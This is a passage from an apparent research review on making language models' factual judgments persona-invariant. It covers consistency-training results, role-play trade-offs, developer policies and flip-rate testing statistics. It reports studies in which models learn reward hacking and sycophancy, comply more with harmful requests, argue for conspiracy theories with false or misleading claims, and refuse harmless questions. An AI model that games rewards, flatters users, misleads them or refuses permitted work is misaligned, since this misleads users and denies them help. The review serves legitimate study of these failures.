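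- *Self-refinement* has the model improve its own draft.
- *Self-rewarding* has the model score its own response, and includes the score in the training text.

None of the seven methods takes a vote over personas, though multi-view consistency similarly looks for agreement across framings. The table shows the average change in each flaw, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. Negative numbers are improvements.

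| Flaw | Average rate before | Five response-generating methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −27.7 to −1.5 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −5.3 to +0.2 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −3.9 to +2.5 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | −1.7 to +7.8 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The paper reports 602 training runs, though the runs in its results tables add up to 682. Results varied greatly between runs, so the direction of a change is often more informative than its average size. ACT increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs, which is very unlikely to be chance, while BCT increased it in 13 of 20, which could easily be chance.

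The large improvements from ACT and BCT may also be due to the models losing their abilities. In one table, the models score 28% on MMLU after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other methods and 25% for guessing. A model that has lost most of its abilities may be unable to hack a reward, but it can still tell a user "that's correct". The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper's other table of MMLU scores gives much lower figures for the five other methods. Still, these results are weaker evidence about ACT and BCT than the percentages make them seem.

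On Llama 3.1 8B, the five response-generating methods raised sycophancy much more when the original model had no assistant training. The average increase was 19.8 points when the researchers had built the flaw into the base model, compared with an average change of −0.2 points when they had built it into the instruction-tuned version. This is somewhat reassuring, since most models that people give personas to are instruction-tuned.

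The five methods usually reduced reward hacking in smaller models, but in 10 runs on models with 70 billion parameters, they increased it every time, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may exploit loopholes more coherently, so that consistency reinforces the habit. They treat the result as exploratory because they ran each combination only once at this size.

### Why did consistency help some flaws and worsen others?

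Africa and Mani's first explanation concerns selection. Suppose a method generates several responses, scores them and trains the model on the highest-scoring one. Let η(s) be the share of responses with score s that show the flaw. They prove that selection increases the flaw if η(s) rises with the score and reduces it if η(s) falls.

For example, suppose half of a model's responses get a high score and half get a low one, and the flaw appears in 60% of the high-scoring responses and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random response shows the flaw half the time. The best of three responses has a high score seven times out of eight, so it shows the flaw 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 57.5% of the time. If the flaw were equally common at every score, picking the best response would not make it more or less frequent.

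In most of Africa and Mani's tests, η(s) was nearly flat, varying by less than 10 points between high and low scores. Training on a single response, with no selection, also worked about as well as choosing among several. They therefore attribute most of the effect to a shift in the training text. The generated responses can differ from the model's usual ones, for instance in style, and training on them can change the model whichever candidate is selected.

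Their own control fits this account for reward hacking but not for sycophancy. The control trained models on a single response, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. It reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, more than some of the methods with selection. But it lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points, while four of the five other methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. Something about scoring, filtering or revising responses therefore seems to increase sycophancy. However, most of those methods also sampled responses more randomly than the control did, so the comparison isn't clean.

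Consistency training may also strengthen habits that are already stable. When two models of different sizes generated training responses to the same prompts, the responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas each reward hack was different. If consistency training does strengthen stable habits, the worst persona errors to train on would be the ones a model makes the same way every time.

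These findings are consistent with the earlier successes of ACT and BCT on sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models that usually answered well when the user gave no opinion, so those answers were good ones to copy. Africa and Mani say that their flawed models often showed the flaw even on clean prompts. It is less obvious how a sycophantic model would do this, since their example of a clean prompt only asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with. Perhaps the models had learned to write approvingly whatever the user said. Both results fit the rule that the training can only be as good as the answers it copies.

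### The default answer is also a persona's answer

A model with no assigned persona answers as its default persona, the helpful assistant, so its answers aren't neutral. Training every persona to match the default therefore teaches them all to judge facts as that assistant does. Nobody seems to have tested how this affects a model whose default is slanted, but some consequences follow from the method.

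Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 medical questions correctly by default and 870 when told it is a neurologist. As a neurologist, it corrects 50 of its default errors and makes 30 new ones. Training it to give exactly its default answers as a neurologist would remove the 30 new errors but also the 50 corrections, lowering its score to 850. If it answered 600 correctly when told it is a kindergartener, the same training would raise that score to 850.

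Errors that lean in one direction do more damage than the same number of scattered errors because, by the reasoning of Wilson and colleagues, they add up during training instead of cancelling. For example, an assistant that has learned to be cautious might say "yes" too often when asked whether a food is dangerous. A toxicologist persona might have answered correctly, but consistency training would teach it to be too cautious on these questions as well. Refusals could spread in the same way. If the assistant declines to state the maximum dose of a drug, a pharmacist persona would learn to decline too.

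The training also removes a warning sign. Before training, a user who put the same question to the assistant and toxicologist personas would see them disagree and might look the answer up. After training, both give the same wrong answer, and their agreement looks like confirmation. An error shared by every persona would therefore be harder to notice, though it might be easier to correct once someone does, because there is only one answer to fix.

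Taking a vote over personas could avoid some of this, since a correct majority can overrule a biased default. But the result depends on which personas the trainer chooses. A panel of flat-earthers would vote that the Earth is flat, and a panel of cautious professionals might share the assistant's bias. Even the personas in a varied panel are all produced by one network, and the correlations between their errors suggest that the panel provides far fewer independent opinions than it has members.

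### Choosing better targets

The easiest remedy is to filter the training targets by how consistently the model gives the same answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses the majority answer as a positive training target only when its share of the votes is large and well ahead of the runner-up's. A trainer using personas might keep only the questions on which at least 80% of them agree. A softer version, by Wang and colleagues, makes more cautious updates when the vote is divided. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

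This kind of filtering removes answers the model is unsure of, which are often wrong. It can't remove confident mistakes, and the model is likely to be confident in a slanted default answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly says that such safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. Wei and colleagues' filter against sycophancy was stronger because it compared the model's answers with known correct ones.

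That kind of outside check is the second remedy. The reinforcement learning on maths with mixed personas is the purest example, since it rewarded only right answers. Where there is no complete answer key, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses external tools to check answers and gives verified ones more weight in the vote. For factual questions, a trainer could check answers against a trusted reference work.

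Developers can also train a judge on questions with known answers and use it to score answers to the rest. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) tested this in *Beyond Majority Vote* with models that identify objects in images. When the images differed from the usual kind, rewarding agreement made one model less accurate on five of six test sets and another less accurate on all six. Rewards from the judge were more reliable. In one example, the model usually answers "bird" for a picture of a hummingbird, so a majority vote favours the vaguer answer, while the judge's score shifts the reward towards "hummingbird".

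Majority voting can work better than a judge. In the maths experiments of Wilson and colleagues, it pointed the training slightly closer to the correct direction than an off-the-shelf reward model (a model trained to predict which responses are good) did. This is probably because errors in maths are more scattered and mostly cancel out in a vote, whereas a preference for vague answers affects many pictures, so voting reinforces it.

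Outside judges and stronger models can also be biased. When Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to choose the training responses, sycophancy still rose in 18 of 20 runs, though by only 1.5 points on average. In another test, they replaced half of the training responses with ones from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the reduction in reward hacking shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. Using responses from a model the same size as the one in training increased the reduction from 19.5% to 39.0%. The 24.9% and 19.5% figures should describe the same condition, so differences of about 5 points may be noise, but the larger contrast suggests that a more capable source doesn't guarantee a better result. For factual judgments, an outside label should come from evidence about the fact, such as a reference work or a calculation, and not from a model's preference for one response over another.

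The third remedy is to correct the default before matching anything to it. Africa and Mani recommend this for stable flaws such as sycophancy, and the near-zero change in the instruction-tuned Llama model gives it some support. For personas, the trainer could test the default on a sample of questions with known answers, checking for low accuracy and for errors that lean the same way. If the expert personas do better on some subject, the trainer could compare their answers with the default's to look for its mistakes. Ordinary training on right answers could then fix the errors found, and consistency training could spread the corrected judgments to the other personas.

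This order seems the most promising because it needs an answer key only for a sample of questions, while consistency training can use questions without one. It depends on the sample covering the subjects where the default is slanted. The trainer would also need to repeat the test afterwards, since consistency training can change behaviour it wasn't aimed at. In Africa and Mani's experiments, the average score for complying with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score went up in 489 of 494 runs.

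## What does invariance cost when a persona is wanted?

How much a model loses depends on how broadly it applies the training. If it learns only to keep its judgments on sincere factual questions the same, it loses little, since it can still give the right answer in a pirate's voice. If it learns to ignore personas in general, it becomes useless for much of what people want personas for. Both outcomes have already occurred. Reinforcement learning on maths with mixed personas slightly raised one model's persona fidelity, while BCT stopped another model from adopting any identity from facts in its prompt.

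### Fiction and games

A player in a fantasy game might ask the court wizard whether the Moon makes its own light, and in that world it may well do so. An over-trained model would have the wizard explain that the Moon reflects sunlight, because a pupil learning astronomy might ask the question in the same words.

Games also need characters who lie or don't know things. If a murder suspect answers every question accurately, the player can solve the mystery just by asking. Zhang's experiments showed that many open-weight models already let characters use information they couldn't have. Training a model to use all its knowledge on every question would presumably make this worse, though players would notice the problem immediately.

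### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers sometimes give a model many personas and have each one fill in a questionnaire, because this costs less than surveying real people. Invariance is defined only for factual judgments, so well-targeted training should not change the opinions each persona gives. But an over-trained model would give a retired farmer and a student the same default opinions, and the simulated population would hardly disagree about anything.

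Knowledge questions are a problem even for well-targeted training. A survey might ask whether antibiotics kill viruses to find out how many people wrongly think so. If every simulated respondent answers correctly, nobody will appear to hold the misconception. The loss may be small in practice, because models are already bad at imitating what people don't know.

The researcher could instead ask what share of people with a given background would say that antibiotics kill viruses. An invariant model can answer that question because it has one right answer, although the model's estimate may be poor.

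### Tutoring at a learner's level

Some of the simplifications teachers use are false. A seven-year-old may hear that you can't take 5 from 3, then learn a few years later that the answer is −2. An invariant tutor couldn't say that the subtraction is impossible, but it could say "not with the numbers we've used so far", which is true and hardly any more difficult. Most simplifications can probably be qualified in this way, as long as the training doesn't also push the tutor towards an adult's vocabulary.

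Withholding an answer is harder to reconcile with the definition used so far, under which a model that withholds its verdict has changed it. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor who gives hints without revealing the solution. A model that did this well would count as a failure. BCT would worsen the problem by training the tutor on default responses, which usually give the answer away.

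The definition therefore needs an exception for answers that the model withholds on purpose. A tutor may withhold the answer, but its verdict on the student's own attempt should stay fixed, so it shouldn't accept a wrong answer.

### Professional roles tied to a place or a rulebook

American accounting rules let a company value its inventory as if it sold the newest items first, a method called "last in, first out". International standards, which listed companies in the European Union use for their group accounts, forbid it. Suppose a developer writes "You are an accountant preparing the group accounts of a listed German manufacturer", and an employee asks, "Can we use last in, first out?" The right answer is no, but a model given no persona might assume American rules and say yes. Over-training it to give the same answer under every persona would teach it to say yes as the manufacturer's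 accountant too.

This is probably the most harmful of the four failures, because the answer sounds professional and the employee has no reason to doubt it. Moving the country into the question solves the problem in a test set, but employees won't restate their country in every question. The model has to keep using facts about the situation in the system prompt while learning to ignore the character. So the training data should include pairs in which changing the persona's country or rulebook changes the right answer.

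### Did role-play survive in a trained model?

*Disentangling Intent from Role* tests these drawbacks most directly, though it trains refusals rather than factual answers. It trained two small models to refuse harmful requests under a persona as they would without one. Its loss gives equal weight to the preference for safe responses and to KL matching with the model's own persona-free response (the teacher), and a tenth of that weight to ordinary fine-tuning.

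The researchers then tested role-playing on CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark, and counted how often the models refused harmless requests. They also counted refusals for a version trained without the teacher, but did not test its role-playing.

| Model | Training | Character consistency | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 2.83 | 5.4 |
| | Without the teacher | – | 11.4 |
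| | Full method | 2.82 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 2.69 | 12.8 |
| | Without the teacher | – | 18.5 |
| | Full method | 2.63 | 17.9 |

Role-playing hardly changed on Qwen, where five of the benchmark's twelve measures rose, five fell and two stayed the same. On Llama, eleven of the twelve fell, so the small loss there looks real.

The increase in refusals is larger, but it seems more likely to come from the rest of the training, which taught the models to prefer refusals to harmful answers, than from the persona-free teacher. Both models refused more when trained without the teacher. On one set of 100 harmless requests, Qwen refused 11 before training, 25 after training without the teacher and 16 after the full method. Qwen also lost about 8 points on a set of school science questions, but it lost nearly as many without the teacher.

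Two features of the method probably preserved the models' ability to role-play. The persona-free teacher was used only for harmful requests, so it didn't train the models to use their default voice in ordinary conversation. The researchers also rewrote a third of their 15,000 ordinary training examples in the voices of random personas, so that the models wouldn't associate personas with harmful content.

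The training may still have weakened the character's voice on the requests it covered. In one example, a "gruff, chaotic trickster" uses thick dialect to explain how to make a bomb before the training. Afterwards it refuses, as intended, but the dialect is gone and only a hint of the character remains. If training for consistent factual judgments had the same effect, a pirate might drop the accent whenever someone asked a factual question. CharacterEval scores wouldn't necessarily show this.

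### Can the model still tell its personas apart?

A model can stay in character when questioned and still make all its characters alike. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, measured this kind of damage, although they were studying harmful fine-tuning and not training for invariance. They gave models 100 personas and asked each one to rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times over. From the ratings they calculated two numbers:

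- **Susceptibility** is how much the personas differ. For each statement, take every persona's average rating, find the standard deviation of these averages, then average over the statements.
- **Robustness** is how repeatable each persona is. Take the standard deviation of a persona's ten ratings of one statement, average over all personas and statements, and divide 1 by the result.

If three personas give a statement average ratings of 1, 3 and 5, the standard deviation is 2. If over-training moved all three ratings to 3, the standard deviation would be 0, which is right for a fact but wrong for a moral opinion. A trainer could therefore measure the spread on both kinds of question to check that it shrinks towards zero on facts but stays near the original model's on opinions.

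More spread between personas isn't always better. After fine-tuning on insecure code, four models' susceptibility rose by 70% on average because the personas had become cruder. The share of GPT-4o's ratings that were 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%. Robustness fell by 75%, but it also fell by 60% after harmless fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the instability came from fine-tuning itself. MMLU scores showed no detectable loss, so a knowledge test can miss this sort of damage. Susceptibility also doesn't measure which persona holds which opinions, so it wouldn't change if a monk and a mercenary swapped all of theirs.

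Costa and Vicente also looked inside one of the models. They recorded its activations after 1,000 persona prompts and calculated how many independent directions the personas varied along, using the participation ratio

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance along one direction. Two directions with variances 4 and 4 give 64/32 = 2, while variances of 7 and 1 give 64/50 = 1.28, because nearly all the variation lies along one of them. In the last layer of Qwen3-235B, the ratio was 10.5% lower after the harmful fine-tuning than in the original model. For a trainer of invariance, this number might reveal that personas were merging before their answers did, but nobody seems to have tried it for that purpose.

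### Limiting what the training covers

The simplest way to limit the training is to use only sincere factual questions, meaning those where the user will take the reply as information about the world. A classifier can pick out factual questions fairly well, but sincerity depends on the context. One way to teach the difference would be to use the same question in two contexts. For example, if a pupil asks Aristotle whether the Earth moves, the target is the true answer in Aristotle's voice, but if the question is a line in a stage dialogue, the target is whatever the original model wrote for the character.

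Role-play examples can also have a loss of their own. Costa and Vicente suggest an experiment in which a model undergoes harmful fine-tuning while a second objective keeps its answers under each persona close to those of the original model. The same idea would suit invariance. Let π₀ be the original model and π the one in training. The loss could be

KL(π₀(v | x) ‖ π(v | x, p)) + λ · KL(π₀(y | z, p) ‖ π(y | z, p)).

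The first term covers sincere factual questions x and compares only the verdict v with the one the original model gives without a persona. The second covers fiction, opinions and other prompts z, and compares the whole response y with the original model's response under the same persona p. The trainer chooses λ, the weight on the second term. Training this way would make the personas agree on facts while preserving their differences elsewhere. The method is untested, and it would preserve the original model's stereotypes along with its characters.

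### Judging without the persona, then speaking in character

A third approach needs no training. An application could send the user's question to a copy of the model that has no persona, then pass the verdict to the persona to put in its own words. The five-year-old persona would receive the answer "no" before using the torch and the ball in its reply.

Christian and Mazor (2026) tested the first half of this idea in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They varied the race and gender of a person in the question, and which side of a dispute the user was on. They didn't assign personas, and the questions had no factual answer. In 65 scenarios, such as a loan application, the model had to answer yes or no. The researchers compared the log odds of "yes" with and without race and gender in the prompt. A difference of 1 in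 log odds means the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Instruction | Average difference, Qwen2.5-7B | Average difference, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would decide if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge a version without them, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

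The instructions somewhat reduced favouritism between groups, but each one moved the answers further from what the model would have said without the information. That distance is the measure that matters for persona invariance. Asking a model to imagine that it didn't have the information was the worst method.

Showing the model an answer from a copy that really hadn't seen the information worked much better. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer, so they were closer to it than with no instruction, and neither still had a significant bias towards any group.

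The results for disputes were less consistent. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user, but 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor regard this as knowing sycophancy. A model playing a persona might similarly overrule a verdict that doesn't suit the character, so the application should check the final answer against that verdict.

The application should also remove the persona rather than leave that to the model. When researchers told models to disregard race and gender and gave them a way to consult a copy of themselves, the models consulted the copy in at most 35% of cases, and Qwen usually left gendered pronouns in the question. Deleting a system prompt is much easier than removing every clue to someone's gender.

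Getting the judgment first from a copy without a persona leaves the model unchanged, so a developer can use this method in a tutoring app and turn it off in a game. It requires an extra call to the model and adds some delay. The application also has to give the copy relevant details, such as that the accountant works in Germany, and the copy can't interpret a question like "and the other one?" without the earlier conversation.

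### Is it enough to ask for accuracy?

A developer could tell the persona to stick to the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction on a model that was given a conclusion to argue for rather than a persona. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. In one experiment the prompt permitted lying, and in another, with new participants, it required accurate and truthful arguments. A separate AI system with web access checked the claims.

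| | Lying permitted | Accuracy demanded |
|---|---|---|
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Rise in belief after arguments for it (0–100 scale) | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Fall in belief after arguments against it | 12.9 | 11.0 |

One sentence in the prompt therefore removed most of the false claims and had almost no downside when the model was arguing for the facts. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, the model didn't, and often argued against it instead. In the rest, it still increased belief in the theory by selecting true facts that seemed to support it and leaving out their context. A definition of invariance based on verdicts misses this problem, because each statement can be accurate while the whole misleads.

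Telling a model to be accurate probably works best when the model detects that it is departing from the truth, as when it argues for a conspiracy theory. Results are less consistent when a cue distorts the model's answers without requiring anything false, as with ChatGPT-3.5's stereotyped personas and the user self-descriptions that Akpinar and colleagues tested.

Unlike training, an instruction protects users only if the developer includes it. Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models with prompts that allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations, and 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. So GPT-5.2 usually resisted the prompt without any help from the developer, presumably because of how OpenAI trained it. The experiment didn't test whether this resistance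 also makes GPT-5.2 worse at writing a conspiracy theorist for a novelist.

Nobody seems to have compared training and prompting on the same personas. For a single application, it makes sense to try an accuracy instruction or a separate judgment first, since both take little work and are easy to undo. Training is worth its risks mainly for a company whose model will be used by thousands of developers, including some who are careless or dishonest.

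### What developers' published rules say

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic's models should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic uses the document in training and that it "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Its treatment of role-play therefore has practical consequences. Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for lines that a model speaks as devil's advocate or as another character. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, counts these among the exceptions to a personal rule against lying. Persona invariance should apply instead to sincere assertions, which the speaker offers as true.

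OpenAI made honesty and transparency one of the five values in its October 2026 Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Developers direct their applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets. A new subsection explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an earlier update, in August, that covered false or unsupported premises.

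These principles fit the distinction between a portrayal and an answer, but the model still has to judge which the user wants. OpenAI presents the revision as a way to help models judge situations that their instructions don't address.

### Should a developer be able to set a persona's beliefs?

The case for letting a persona hold false beliefs starts with what the developer knows about the audience. A medical school may want a simulated patient who is sure that antibiotics cure colds, so that students can practise correcting the belief. A museum may want a medieval monk with a medieval view of the heavens. The developer knows that visitors understand the monk's view is medieval, but the company that trained the model doesn't know that they do.

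OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) favours AI that many people can "access, understand, and help shape" over AI controlled by a few. If only the company that trains a model can decide what every persona holds true, its mistakes will reach every application, and a developer who knows better can't correct them.

The case against is that users usually can't see the system prompt. A museum visitor knows to discount what the monk says about planets, but someone chatting with a friendly health adviser doesn't know that the developer sells supplements and told the adviser to believe in them. People are also poor at noticing when this happens. In Costello and colleagues' experiments without the accuracy instruction, participants rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one.

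The seemingly decisive objection to hidden beliefs doesn't apply to the monk or the patient. Developers should be free to set a character's beliefs as long as users know they are talking to a character and get the model's own judgment when they sincerely ask "is that really true?" Giving that judgment needn't end the performance. Models that Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned to portray historical figures often took back a false claim while staying in character.

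Some users will never think to ask. A correction can still help them. In the same GPT-4o experiments, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims reduced belief in the theory to below its starting level. But researchers who knew exactly what the model had told those participants gave them the correction within minutes. A supplement seller has no reason to provide one. So a persona should give the true answer on health, money and voting unless the fiction is obvious, even if the developer has asked for something else.

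## How can invariance be verified?

One repeatable change of verdict is enough to show that a model isn't persona-invariant, but no finite number of tests can show that it is, because they may have missed a counterexample. A tester can only measure how often the verdict changes and put an upper limit on that rate for a stated set of questions and personas. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the same asymmetry for all consistency checks, of which tests of invariance are the simplest kind.

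Such checks can find errors without an answer key. If a model answers the same factual question "yes" as a carpenter and "no" as a lawyer, at least one answer is wrong. Fluri and colleagues used this principle to find mistakes in a chess engine that plays better than any human. Mirroring a position so that the players swap places shouldn't affect who is winning, and neither should rotating a board with no pawns and no castling. In some positions, these changes altered the engine's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. An answer key is still useful when testing personas, because it shows which answer is wrong and exposes a model that gives the same wrong answer under every persona.

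### Building the test

A basic test has six steps:

1. Choose questions with settled answers, and put any country, date or rulebook the answer depends on into the question. Include true and false versions of each claim, so that a model can't pass by always saying "no".
2. Choose personas that weren't in the training data.
3. Ask each question under each persona and with no persona, in a new conversation every time.
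4. Repeat every prompt at least twice.
5. Record the verdicts, treating a refusal or "I don't know" as a verdict of its own.
6. Count the flips and subtract those that random variation would produce anyway.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the verdict changes when only the persona changes.

The personas in step 2 need to differ from the training personas in more than name. In the maths experiment by Oh and colleagues, the test personas were new, but some closely resembled the ones in training. A stricter test would use whole kinds of persona that were left out of training. If the training used jobs and levels of education, the test could use fictional characters, conspiracy theorists and people from other centuries.

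Step 5 matters because a script that discards answers it can't read as "A", "B", "C" or "D" would miss refusals. Akpinar and colleagues described one user as a professional swimmer from Colombia and asked which boat builder invented the hovercraft. The model named Christopher Cockerell when the prompt had no description, but with the description it gave no name and replied that the question didn't seem related to the user's background. In 206 of the 2,000 examples they examined, the model refused on the grounds that the question was irrelevant to the person asking.

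The wording of the prompt also needs to vary. Guerra-Solano and Li tested each persona in 48 settings, combining four ways of assigning the persona, four question formats and three levels of randomness. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, average accuracy differed by only 1.6 points between two settings. But of the questions a persona got right in at least one setting, it got 53% wrong in at least one other. This measure is harsh because one wrong answer across the 48 settings is enough to count, and some of those errors are noise. The settings also changed which persona came out best or worst, so a ranking from a single prompt format is weak evidence about the personas.

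### Equal scores can hide many flips

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions as a carpenter and as a lawyer, and gets 80 right each time. The results might look like this:

| | Lawyer right | Lawyer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter right | 60 | 20 |
| Carpenter wrong | 20 | 0 |

The two personas give different verdicts on 40 of the 100 questions, so the flip rate is 40%. But both are 80% accurate, so the persona stability score (PSS), which divides the worst persona's accuracy by the best's, is 80/80 = 1. A model can therefore have a perfect PSS even if its verdicts often change with the persona.

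A common significance test has the same blind spot. Akpinar and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at questions that one condition gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are b questions of one kind and c of the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

In the example, b and c are both 20, so the statistic is 0 and the test finds no difference. If only the carpenter had been right on 30 questions and only the lawyer on 10, the statistic would be 10, a value very unlikely to arise by chance. Both cases have 40 flips in total. McNemar's test is a good way to find out whether a persona makes a model less accurate, but it can't establish invariance.

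A tester with an answer key should report separately how many answers change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right. Twenty changes in each direction require different repairs than 40 changes from right to wrong.

### Subtracting the noise

A model that samples its words at random will sometimes contradict itself with no change of persona. Suppose it answers "no" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt will disagree if one gives "no" and the other "yes", which has probability

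0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

If a tester runs the model once as a carpenter and once as a lawyer, its answers to such questions will differ 18% of the time even if the persona has no effect.

To correct for this, the tester needs two runs with the persona and two without. Let D(p, 0) be how often an answer with the persona disagrees with one without it. Let D(p, p) and D(0, 0) be how often two answers from the same condition disagree. The corrected flip rate is

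D(p, 0) − ½[D(p, p) + D(0, 0)].

For a yes-or-no question, if a is the probability of "no" without the persona and b is the probability with it, the formula simplifies to (a − b)². The corrected rate is zero only when the persona leaves the probabilities unchanged, as the definition of invariance requires.

| Chance of "no", no persona | Chance of "no", persona | Raw flip rate | Noise | Corrected flip rate |
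|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 18% | 64% |

The second row shows why both conditions need repeats. This persona makes the model more decisive, so its answers vary less. Subtracting only the no-persona condition's 18% noise would give an impossible rate of −8%.

The corrected rate squares the difference a − b, which makes small shifts look tiny. In the second row, the persona changed the probability of "no" by 10 points, but the corrected rate is only 1%. A tester should therefore also report a − b, using extra repeats on the questions where the answer seems to have shifted. Four runs are far too few to judge any single question, so the corrected rate is meaningful only as an average over many questions.

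Setting the model to choose its most probable word each time removes most of the noise, but users rarely get the model in that setting. Hosted models can still vary slightly with this setting, and some services don't offer it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, used GPT-5-mini, which has a fixed level of randomness. To measure the noise, the researchers had 1,000 personas answer 15 questions three times each, using a new call each time. They collected 45,000 responses this way, so repeating prompts on this scale is practical.

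Open-ended answers can vary a lot even when the prompt stays the same. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) compared the brands that chatbots recommended, using an overlap score where 1 means identical lists. Repeats of the same prompt scored only 0.50 to 0.61. Different personas scored 0.22 to 0.35, so the personas had an effect, but a tester who skipped the repeats would have attributed all of the difference to the personas.

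### What can a test with no flips show?

Suppose a tester draws a question and a persona at random, compares the verdicts with and without the persona, and does this for 300 independent draws. None of them flips. If the true flip rate were r, the chance of this would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is at most about 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. The table gives the upper limit for some other results.

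| Independent trials | Flips | Upper limit on the flip rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 1.4% |

These limits apply to the raw rate, which includes noise. If many of a model's answers are uncertain, some will flip even if personas don't affect them. In that case, the tester should calculate a confidence interval for the noise-corrected rate instead.

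Testers can easily run trials that aren't independent. A tester could also get 300 trials by asking 10 questions under 30 personas each. But if each question tends to flip under all personas or none, the 300 trials provide little more evidence than 10 independent ones, and the limit could be as high as 26%. Reusing a few personas across many questions causes the same problem.

The limit also applies only to personas like those in the sample. If one persona in 1,000 always makes the model give the wrong verdict, a random test of 300 draws has a 74% chance of missing it. If a developer then builds a popular app around that persona, its users will get the wrong verdict every time, even though the statement about the average was true.

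### A field test on real accounts

Just before the 2026 US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton used almost the same design to test how ChatGPT's memory, which draws on a user's earlier conversations, affects its political answers. The cue was therefore information about the user from those conversations, not an assigned persona.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes the method. The researchers recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question from the user's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were largely factual, such as what had happened at a rally, while others, such as whom to vote for, had no single right answer.

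Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no labels showing which ones were written with memory. The researchers then compared the difference in ratings between answers with and without memory to the difference between answers from the same setting.

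Turning memory on changed the slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than repetition alone did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. This second result is more informative because memory could widen the gap between answers just by making them more variable, but that wouldn't push them consistently towards one side.

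These averages are small, but some individual changes were large. When a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote, the answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to questions about voting, both with memory on.

The researchers think most of the slant came from what the answers emphasised, because they found no substantial differences in sources or tone. A short Nieman Lab item, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), quotes the finding that answers with memory cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter. A test that recorded only a yes-or-no verdict would probably have missed most of this.

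The results are preliminary. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often still has access to a user's full name, approximate location and usage data, so the test may understate how much the answers depend on who is asking. Participants could also hide parts of their answers before sharing them.

The design would still work for testing personas in a real product. A tester could send each question to a tutoring app four times, twice with its usual persona and twice without. The researchers point out that most audits instead send questions directly to the model through a programming interface, which leaves out the instructions, tools and memory of the product that people use.

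### Searching for the worst persona

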